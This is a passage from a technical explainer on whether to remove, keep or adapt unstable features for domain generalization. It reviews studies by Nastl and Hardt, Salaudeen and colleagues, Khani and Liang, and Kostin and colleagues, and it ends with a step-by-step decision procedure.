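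Nastl and Hardt tested 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, no subset did significantly better out-of-domain than the full set. This is useful but limited evidence, because random draws can miss a better subset. Suppose one feature is harmful, ten others are essential, and each feature has an even chance of being in a random subset. Only one subset in 2,048 would then drop the harmful feature and keep the ten essential ones, and 500 draws would include such a subset only about 22% of the time. The check is more convincing for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, since that task has 7 features and therefore only 127 possible subsets.

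The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. The training data come from about 700 schools and the test data from 10 others. Every subset that beat the full set left out the feature for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so Nastl and Hardt had classified it as causal. But the mix of skills differed greatly between the training and test schools.

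This is the result most favourable to the idea of comparing domains. Dropping a feature that causal judgement would have kept improved accuracy in new schools. With 700 training schools, a comparison might have exposed the problem in advance, but Nastl and Hardt didn't test this. Alternatively, the skill's relation to the label may have been the same everywhere, and the models may have seen too few examples of the skills common in the test schools. In that case, comparing correlations could miss the problem.

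*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies to the study along similar lines. It finds that several of the causal features change their relation to the label between domains, while some non-causal features are stable, so it isn't surprising that a model with all features does better. It also objects that Nastl and Hardt did not check that features were stable before including them in the causal set. It argues that the results show that the assumptions behind causal generalization failed in these data, not that causal predictors generalize worse.

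The objection is fair as a point about theory, and Nastl and Hardt largely agree with it. It matters less to someone who has to choose features before seeing the new domain. Only eight of the 16 tasks had two or more training domains with enough data, so in the other eight nobody could have checked stability from the training data as divided. The reply supports selecting features by their stability instead of by causal labels, but it doesn't show that doing so would have beaten using all the features.

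Nastl and Hardt seem to have become more cautious in their practical advice. The first version of their paper, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, recommended training on all available features to anyone who wants to generalize to new domains. The final version limits this advice to "these datasets".

### Why the theory did not help

The theory described earlier guarantees that causal predictors have the lowest worst-case error under three assumptions: the features include all direct causes of the label, these causes determine the label by the same rule in every domain, and the domains differ only in how the features arise. Nastl and Hardt accept this theory but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They point out that smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California, and that social scientists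 consider such variation normal.

Even if the assumptions hold, a worst-case guarantee gives little information about performance in a typical new domain. In the earlier regression example, *X*₁ causes *Y* and *X*₂ is an instrument's reading of *Y*. The pooled regression on both features has a lower error than a regression on *X*₁ alone until the variance of the instrument's noise exceeds 4.5, compared with an average of 1.75 in training. Dropping *X*₂ avoids large errors when the noise is extreme, but it increases the error whenever the variance is below 4.5.

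Nastl and Hardt found the same in simulations with causal, anti-causal and spurious features. They trained models on 1,000 examples, then shifted one kind of variable by 0 to 10 units, where the random noise had a standard deviation of 1. Using all features gave the best accuracy unless the shift affected only the anti-causal features, and even then causal features were best only after a strong shift. But these shifts add a constant to a variable and leave its relation to the others unchanged. Dropping a feature should help most when its correlation with the label reverses, as with the colour of the digits described earlier, and the simulations don't test that case.

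They also suggest why using all features might be best. If the domains contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions, the most accurate classifier for one domain is also the most accurate for every other, so one should approximate it as well as possible. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, but it can fail if the base rate changes. In the earlier example, a page with the word "lab" is probably a faculty page when 22% of pages belong to faculty, but would probably be a student page if only 10% did.

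They name two medical problems where causal reasoning may still help. In the first, hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would predict low risk for patients with asthma, which would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to treat at home. The records came from 78 hospitals, but the policy was common across hospitals, so comparing correlations would probably have kept asthma as a stable feature.

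In the second problem, a Boston hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, and models trained on the raw records from earlier years became much less accurate. Models stayed accurate when experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The grouping gave the features the same meaning before and after the change, without removing them.

### Domain generalization methods against pooled training

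On the eight tasks with enough training domains, Nastl and Hardt also tested five methods that compare domains during training, including IRM, REx and AND-mask. They gave each method all the features. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, which did no better than ordinary models trained on all features. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of one of the two causal selections in 3 of the 8 tasks for IRM, 4 for REx and 5 for AND-mask. This could mean that the methods learned to rely on similar features, or just that they learned little.

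Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one of them. This agrees with the earlier observation that its output easily becomes empty. PC, an older algorithm for finding causes, found some in 4 of 14 tasks, but it classified the number of weeks worked as a cause of unemployment. The features these algorithms selected never did better than the arguably causal ones.

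The DomainBed results from 2020 showed a similar record on images, and according to Nastl and Hardt, the TableShift benchmark showed much the same for tabular data in 2023. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues still reported that no method consistently beat pooled training on either DomainBed or WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications such as tumour detection at new hospitals. There have been individual successes, such as the promising results from 2024 that Nastl and Hardt mention for a causally motivated method on photographs of wild animals.

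Using more features also helped in newer work on intensive care. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its model has the best worst-case performance when it uses only direct causes of the outcome, but in its experiments a version that used all variables did even better. That version also beat IRM, REx and other existing methods in most cases.

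A model can also fail in a new domain for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. In 2024, researchers described one such reason, called *feature contamination*. A neural network may learn features that are uncorrelated with the label along with the useful ones, because training strengthens both in the same units. When the uncorrelated features change in a new domain, they disrupt the predictions. FUD would drop these features if they are measured inputs, such as words, because they do not correlate with the label. But if they are patterns in an image, comparing correlations between pixels and the label would not isolate them.

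### A diffusion model that searches for stable features

The clearest recent claim that selecting stable features improves accuracy comes from Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*. Their method gives every candidate set *s* a score that combines its average loss over the domains with the variance of the loss between domains:

$$U(s) = \bar\ell(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big).$$

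A lower score is better. Like FSUS, the score penalizes variation, but in a model's loss rather than in each feature's correlation. It applies the REx penalty to the choice of features. There are too many feature sets to score them all, so the search works as follows.

1. Build a pool of 500 candidate sets from random choices and ordinary selection methods. Features that look stable according to invariant causal prediction appear in the pool more often.
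2. Train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to recognize what plausible sets look like.
3. Start from random weights between 0 and 1 for all the features. Adjust them in 100 small, partly random steps towards sets that have a low score and that the diffusion model considers plausible.
4. Repeat this ten times, take the *k* features with the largest weights each time, and keep the *k* features that appear most often.

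Malarkkan and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets against seven other selection methods. All the methods selected the same number of features and used the same simple final model, which removes the effect of using fewer features. They measured classification by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The table compares the new method with the lasso, invariant causal prediction (ICP), and direct optimization of the same score without a diffusion model.

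| Dataset | Lasso | Direct optimization | ICP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| Spam | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| Credit card default | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| Ionosphere | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| Activity | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.984 |

The new method also had the lowest squared error on the six regression datasets, between 5.6% and 7.6% below that of ICP, the next best method. These gains appear consistent, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

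The comparison doesn't include a model that uses all features. Given the results of Nastl and Hardt, this is the most important baseline, because the new method could be the best of eight ways to select features and still be worse than not selecting any. Malarkkan and colleagues created the domains themselves, by splitting the data on chosen attributes or transforming groups of features. Selecting stable features may work better on these artificial shifts than on real differences between hospitals or regions.

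The penalty for variation also seems too weak to explain the gains. If a set of features had losses of 0.3 in one domain and 0.5 in another, the average would be 0.4 and the variance 0.01. At the default λ of 0.1, the penalty would add just 0.001 to the score. With losses of this size, the method would mostly choose the set with the lowest average loss, as pooled training does.

Some of the results are hard to explain or inconsistent. On the Ionosphere and Activity datasets, the seven other methods score within 0.04 of each other, while the new method scores about 0.14 higher than the best of them. The paper doesn't explain why these two datasets are so different from the rest. For credit card default, the new method scores 0.762 in the main results but 0.725 in the table of component tests, which would put it behind ICP. In that second table, the method also has a lower error on one regression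 dataset without ICP (20.3) than with it (22.9). On another dataset, the new method varies least across domains according to the text, but two other methods vary slightly less in the paper's table.

The experiment provides only weak evidence that selecting stable features improves accuracy, because it didn't use real domains or include a model with all features.

### What average accuracy can hide

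All these comparisons use average accuracy over a whole test domain. Across many models, this average usually rises with in-domain accuracy, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare, since a model that relied on them would gain accuracy in-domain and lose it elsewhere. In the chest X-ray result described earlier, Salaudeen and colleagues found a large subset with the opposite pattern, which challenges this interpretation.

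Their procedure, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of different models on the same domains. It records each model's in-domain accuracy and which examples from the new domain the model classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset of *S* examples on which the models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse. Each of the *n* test examples receives a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the search minimizes

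$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a_{\text{in}},\, a_{\text{out}}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. It is computed after a transformation that spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues repeat the search for many subset sizes. The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

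| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

These shares are easy to misread, because this kind of search can find a large subset on which the better model does worse overall, even if it does worse on only a few of the individual examples. Suppose model A classifies 750 of 1,000 new images correctly and model B 700. Both are right on 600, only A on 150, only B on 100, and neither on 150. Removing the 150 images that only A gets right leaves 850, on which A is right 71% of the time and B 82%. This subset contains 85% of the images, but B does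 better than A on only 100 of them. Likewise, the 77% figure for chest X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on each image in that 77%.

Picking the subset after the fact therefore weakens the claim about size, but it doesn't make the whole result an artefact. If the models' errors differed only by chance, the reversal would disappear for models that played no part in the search, but it remained. It also remained, though weaker, when Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some families of network designs and tested with others. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

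These checks use new models but the same test examples. They show that certain images are reliably difficult for models with high in-domain accuracy, but not that one could recognize such images in advance. Testing that would require describing the subset using part of the test data and checking whether the description predicts a reversal in the rest.

The available descriptions are only partly informative. In the wildlife data, the selected images more often show animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tend to show centred animals in daylight. In the X-ray data, a category of lung-lining disorders has a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. Automatically generated descriptions such as "extreme weather conditions" were too inconsistent to be useful.

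The cause of the reversal is also less certain than the reversal itself. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations, but wrong labels could have a similar effect. If an X-ray of a healthy patient is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to predict "no finding" and be marked wrong. The near-zero correlation for the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because that group mixes wrongly labelled images with ones that are hard to classify. Having experts relabel a sample from the subset would help to distinguish the two explanations.

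OODSelect doesn't compare feature sets, so it can't show that removing features would have helped on these images. But it limits what one can conclude from the 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt, because the full set of features might have the best average accuracy and still do worse than a selected set for some groups of people. One could test this by comparing the two sets on groups chosen before looking at the results, such as age groups or hospital departments.

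## Deciding whether to remove, keep or adapt an unstable feature

A set of features with the best average accuracy can still fail in some domains, so the choice depends partly on how much those failures matter. Suppose a model that uses only stable features is right 75% of the time in every domain. Adding an unstable feature raises accuracy to 85% where its correlation with the label holds, but lowers it to 55% where the correlation reverses.

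If the link holds in a share *h* of new domains, average accuracy with the feature is 55 + 30*h* percent, which exceeds 75% when *h* is above two thirds. More generally, if the feature adds *g* points where the link holds and costs *c* points where it fails, keeping it raises the average when

$$h > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

Removing it always gives the better worst case, 75% instead of 55%.

*h* is hard to estimate from a few training domains. If the link held in two thirds of all domains, it would still hold in all four training domains 20% of the time. That chance drops below 5% only with eight or more training domains.

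Average accuracy is a sensible aim when one model runs across many domains and errors do about the same harm in each, such as when a company sorts web pages from thousands of universities. Worst-case accuracy matters more when a failure in one domain does serious harm. If a model is right 55% of the time at one hospital and 85% at others, patients at the first hospital don't benefit from the higher accuracy elsewhere.

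A middle option is to judge a model by the accuracy it reaches in at least a chosen share of domains. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* mentions an earlier method, QRM, that lets the user set this share. If the feature's link to the label holds in 80% of domains, a user who wants good accuracy in 75% of domains should keep the feature, but one who wants it in 90% should remove it.

### How removal can hurt some groups and help others

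In this example, removing the unstable feature lowers accuracy because that feature carries information the stable ones lack. Khani and Liang (2021) show in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removal can lower accuracy even when the other features fully determine the label.

In linear regression without noise and with fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The analysis covers the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which standard training tends to find. Including a spurious feature changes which set that is.

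In an invented example, the true rule is *Y* = 2*X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃, and the spurious feature is *S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ − *X*₃. In the training data, only *X*₁ varies, while *X*₂ and *X*₃ are always 0. Without *S*, the smallest weights that fit give the prediction 2*X*₁. With *S*, which equals *X*₁ throughout the training data, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on *X*₁ and 1 on *S*, so the prediction is *X*₁ + *S*, or 2*X*₁ + *X*₂ − *X*₃. The squared errors on two new groups are as follows.

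| New examples | With *S* | Without *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: *X*₂ = 1, *X*₃ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group B: *X*₂ = 0, *X*₃ = 1 | 4 | 1 |

*S* carries information about *X*₂ and *X*₃, which did not vary in the training data. That information happens to be right for group A and wrong for group B. Removing *S* therefore raises the error for A and lowers it for B, and the average error rises if A makes up more than three quarters of the new examples.

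The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let θ be the true weights, β the weights with which the other features determine *S*, and *w* the weight the model gives to *S*. If *u* is the part of a new example that lies in directions the training data did not cover, the prediction error is

$$\theta^\top u \ \text{ without } S, \qquad (\theta - w\beta)^\top u \ \text{ with } S.$$

We can't tell from the training data which of the two errors is smaller, because those data lack *u*. In this noiseless setting, both errors are zero once the training data cover every direction, so the problem mainly concerns small or narrow datasets.

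Khani and Liang also show that removing a spurious feature can make a model more sensitive to other spurious features and can lower accuracy in balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. On the university pages, for example, a classifier that can no longer use "19" might give more weight to a server name. Their results from neural networks on celebrity photographs and toxic online comments are consistent with the linear analysis.

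As a remedy, they propose a form of self-training. One model, which uses the spurious feature, labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from these labels without using the feature. They report that this removes the feature without reducing overall accuracy. In the invented example, though, the second model would reproduce the first model's mistakes. It would learn 2*X*₁ + *X*₂ − *X*₃, and its squared error for group B would still be 4. It would no longer depend on *S* itself, which helps if the relation between *S* and the other features changes.

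### A penalty instead of removal

Removal sets a feature's weight to zero, and pooled training gives the feature whatever weight suits the training domains. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues published in 2021, covers the range in between. It uses a variable *A*, the anchor, that records where the data came from, and chooses the coefficients *b* that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-b^\top X)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-b^\top X)\big)^2\big].$$

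Here *P*_A replaces a quantity with its best linear prediction from *A*, and *I* leaves it unchanged. If *A* records the domain, the first term contains the variation in errors around each domain's average, and the second contains those averages. With γ = 1 the two terms add to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between domains.

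In the earlier model, *X*₁ causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*₂, and each domain shifts *X*₂ by its own constant. If these constants have variance *V*, anchor regression gives *X*₂ a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ*V*). With *V* = 2 and γ = 10, the coefficient is 0.045, compared with 0.25 for pooled regression. The table shows how the mean squared error in a new domain depends on how far its shift is from the training average.

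| Shift of *X*₂ | Pooled regression | Anchor regression, γ = 10 | *X*₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.88 | 1.12 | 1 |

Anchor regression loses most of the benefit of *X*₂ when the shift is small, but it protects against larger shifts. Its coefficients minimize the worst-case error over all shifts up to a limit, here √(γ*V*) ≈ 4.5. Choosing γ therefore means deciding how much larger than the training shifts the new ones may be.

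The method protects only against shifts that add something to a variable. In the coloured digits, both labels and both colours are equally common in every domain, so the average error in each domain is zero whatever the weight on colour. The penalty therefore has no effect, even if the link between colour and label reverses.

### Learning shared features first

With labelled data from the new domain, one can learn mainly from the stable features and let the others back in only as far as the new data support them. Zhong and colleagues, whose model treats stability as a matter of degree, do this in two stages. First they learn a small set of features from all the source domains together, with separate weights on these features in each domain. Then they fit a model with more features to the *n* target examples by minimizing

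$$\frac{1}{n}\|y-\hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\|\hat y - P\hat y\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The vector ŷ contains the model's predictions, *P*ŷ is the part of them that the shared features can reproduce, and θ contains the weights. The second term penalizes the model for using anything else. A large λ₁ nearly removes the unstable features, and λ₁ = 0 lets the model use them without this penalty.

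With suitable settings, the error in the new domain provably shrinks towards zero as the number of target examples grows. In earlier results of this type, some error from the source domains remained however much target data was used. The proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every domain and that the shared features contribute more to the label than the other features do.

This optimization is impractical for large networks, so the experiments use an approximation called ProjectionNet. It divides a network's features into those that predict only the label, those that predict only the domain, and those that predict both, which represent partly shared features. Average accuracy (%) in new domains, before any training on target data, was as follows:

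| Images | Pooled training | Label-only features | Label-only and partly shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and household objects | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| PACS | 85.2 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| Wild animals | 47.9 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| VLCS | 78.6 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the results as similar to or better than those of the methods they compare. ProjectionNet did better than pooled training on two datasets and worse on the other two. Without target data, including the partly shared features made little difference here, changing the average by less than one point on every dataset.

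It mattered more once they trained on target examples. They conclude that the more invariant features may do well when there are few target examples, and that a more varied set does better when there are many. On VLCS, where models already generalized fairly well, the invariant features still worked well after training on the target.

### Refitting without target labels

A new domain often provides plenty of data but no labels. Stable Feature Boosting, the method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, uses a stable model's predictions as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label.

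The stable features must be independent of the unstable ones within each class, and they must predict the label at least slightly better than chance in the new domain.

In the coloured-digit example of the method, shape predicts the correct label for 75% of the images in every domain, while colour does so for only 10% of the images in the new domain.

1. The stable model gives each image a probability of being positive, which is 75% or 25% depending on its shape.
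2. These probabilities average 62.5% for truly positive images and 37.5% for truly negative ones. The method can estimate both figures without labels, because it knows how reliable the stable model is.
3. Among images with the "positive" colour, only 10% are truly positive. Their average probability is therefore 0.1 × 62.5% + 0.9 × 37.5% = 40%.
4. A correction turns this 40% into an estimate of the true share. If *ε*₁ and *ε*₀ are the accuracies of the provisional labels on positives and negatives, both 0.625 here, the estimate is

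$$\frac{0.40+\varepsilon_0-1}{\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1-1} = \frac{0.025}{0.25} = 10\%.$$

5. The method adds the log-odds from shape and from colour and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate. For an image whose shape and colour both point to "positive", the result is a probability of 25%, so the prediction is "negative".

The adapted model has learned the reversed colour correlation and is 90% accurate in this domain, compared with 75% for shape alone. A weaker stable model would also work, but it would make the denominator in step 4 smaller, so the method would need more unlabelled data.

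In the experiment on coloured digits, pooled training reached 27.9% accuracy in the new domain, IRM 69.7%, and the new method 70.6% before adaptation and 88.1% after it. A model trained on labelled images from the new domain reached 89.9%. Without the correction in step 4 and a separate adjustment of the stable model's probabilities, one round of adaptation reached only 78.0%. When colour predicted the label correctly about half the time, and so gave no useful information, the adapted model scored 69.2% and IRM 69.9%, so trying to adapt lowered accuracy only slightly.

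These figures are somewhat optimistic for a method meant for unlabelled domains, because the researchers used labelled data from the test domain to choose the main training settings for all methods. They did not do this on PACS, where adaptation raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points on each of the four kinds of image. The adapted model was 1.1 to 6.4 points more accurate than pooled training.

On tissue slides from a new hospital, the method gave no real benefit. It reached 90.3%, while pooled training and IRM both reached 90.2%. A lower learning rate and earlier stopping had raised pooled training and IRM by about 20 points over previously published results, far more than the differences between methods. The researchers note that their method can help only where enforcing stability helps.

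Unlabelled data cannot always show how to use a feature. Suppose two features are independent coin tosses, and the label follows one of two rules. Under the first rule, it is positive only when both features are present. Under the second, it is positive only when the first feature is present and the second is absent. The second feature has opposite meanings under the two rules, but unlabelled data and a correct stable model based on the first feature are not enough to tell them apart. Both rules violate the condition that the features are independent within each class.

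When that condition fails, adaptation can also make predictions worse. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the stable feature is a shadow on an X-ray that matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases. The unstable feature is a phrase in the radiologist's report that matches the shadow in 90% of cases, whatever the diagnosis. For reports with the phrase, the average probability of illness is 70%. The correction raises this to 130%, which the method caps at 100%. Its predictions then depend entirely on the phrase and are completely certain, but the phrase matches the diagnosis in only 70% of cases, so adaptation lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%.

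Breaking the condition isn't always harmful. In one simulation where the stable feature directly affected the unstable one, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. There is no simple way to tell harmful violations from harmless ones without labels, so the method is worth testing first on each training domain with its labels hidden.

### Choosing between models with a few target labels

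A few labelled examples from the new domain allow a more direct approach, which is to train several models on different feature sets and see which predicts those examples best. The result of Kostin and colleagues for linear regression, mentioned earlier, means that *n* target labels can separate the best of *M* candidate sets from the others if its squared error in the target is lower by roughly

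$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n}.$$

The table gives log(*M*)/*n* for a few cases. The true threshold also contains constants that depend on the data, so the table shows how the requirement grows but can't be used to calculate how many labels a given project needs.

| Candidate sets | 10 target labels | 50 target labels | 200 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
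| 512 (all subsets of 9 features) | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 1,048,576 (all subsets of 20 features) | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples has a weaker guarantee, with √(log *M*/*n*) in place of log *M*/*n*. For *M* = 8 candidates and *n* = 50 labels, that is 0.20 instead of 0.04. Kostin and colleagues use the following procedure to do better.

1. Fit one regression per candidate set on the source data, and split the target examples into two halves.
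2. Fit a regression to the first half alone. Drop every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it, and if none remain, use this regression.
3. On the second half, form a weighted average of the remaining candidates, with more weight on those that predict better. Drop the candidates that are far from this average.
4. Repeat step 3 until it no longer drops any candidates.

Step 2 keeps the method from doing much worse than one that ignores the source data. The guarantee also requires at least on the order of *d* log(*d*/α) target examples, where *d* is the number of features and α is the failure probability. For the 547 words of the university data and α = 0.05, that is about 5,000 pages, ignoring constant factors, so the theory suits short lists of features. It is not known whether the log *M* factor is necessary.

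Their simulated example shows how the size of the shift affects the choice. The label has two causes, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and two effects, *X*₃ and *X*₄. In the new domain, every feature except *X*₄ shifts by an amount *t*.

| Features used | Squared error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and *X*₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + *t*²/9 |
| *X*₁ only | 2 + *t*² |

When the noise in each variable has a standard deviation of 1, keeping the unstable *X*₃ is best for *t* below about 1.2. Above that, dropping *X*₃ and keeping *X*₄ is best. The last row shows the risk of removing too much. If only *X*₁ differed between the source domains, invariant causal prediction would return only *X*₁, and the model without *X*₂ would fail badly when *X*₂ shifts.

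Large shifts are also the easiest to handle with a few labels, because bad candidates then have much larger errors. With only four labelled examples, the procedure did worst at medium shifts, especially when there were many candidates. Using eight labelled examples greatly reduced this problem.

Kostin and colleagues ran three tests on real data.

- In a laboratory tunnel with a lamp, polarizing filters and light sensors, they predicted one sensor reading after changing the apparatus. Pooled regression on the source data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labels, and an advantage over simply picking the best candidate when there were more.
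- In data on the activity of ten genes in human cells, they predicted one gene from the other nine in a domain where researchers had suppressed another gene. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset, so they used all 512 as candidates, with 5 to 60 labelled cells.
- They also predicted the brightness of the lamp from images of the tunnel, with 21 candidate models on top of a pretrained image network. Models trained only on the source domains all had large errors. Picking the best candidate did worse than training on the target examples alone, and the new procedure avoided this.

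They present these results as curves without stating the size of the gains, and don't describe the gene results in words. The tests also favour adaptation, because the sensor test used a strong shift and, for the genes, they picked the domain that differed most. They set the procedure's two constants by a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee what the theorem requires.

### A procedure for deciding

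The following order puts the questions that need no new data first.

1. **Estimate how much the link could change.** Compare the feature's correlations across the training domains, corrected for base rates and sampling error, and find out how the feature arises. If it comes from the data collection, like the hour of download, remove it. If its link varies only a little and the new domain produces it in the same way, keep it. The remaining steps are for features whose link might weaken substantially or reverse.
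2. **Choose between the average and the worst case.** For the average, estimate the share of new domains in which the link will hold and compare it with *c*/(*g* + *c*). For the worst case, plan to remove the feature, or use a penalty such as anchor regression if you can put a limit on the shift and expect it to be additive.
3. **Check what data the new domain offers.** With no data, keep the plan from step 2. With unlabelled data, consider refitting the feature from provisional labels, but only if it seems independent of the stable features within each class and the method works on training domains with hidden labels. With a few labels, compare a handful of models chosen in advance, including one with all features and one with only the stable ones. With many labels, train on them and let the model use every feature that isn't a known artefact.
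4. **Measure what removal costs.** Hold out each training domain in turn, following the protocol described earlier, and compare the models with and without the feature. The domains where the feature helps give an estimate of *g*, and those where it hurts give an estimate of *c*. Also compare the results for important groups within each domain, since removal can help one group and harm another.

The results of step 4 can reverse the plan. If the aim is average accuracy and removing the feature lowers it on most held-out domains, as dropping the non-causal features did in the 16-task comparison, the feature should stay unless there is a specific reason to expect its link to fail. If the aim is worst-case accuracy, the same loss may be acceptable. But if the feature doesn't hurt in any held-out domain, the data provide no estimate of *c*, and the decision depends on what is known about how the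 feature arises.
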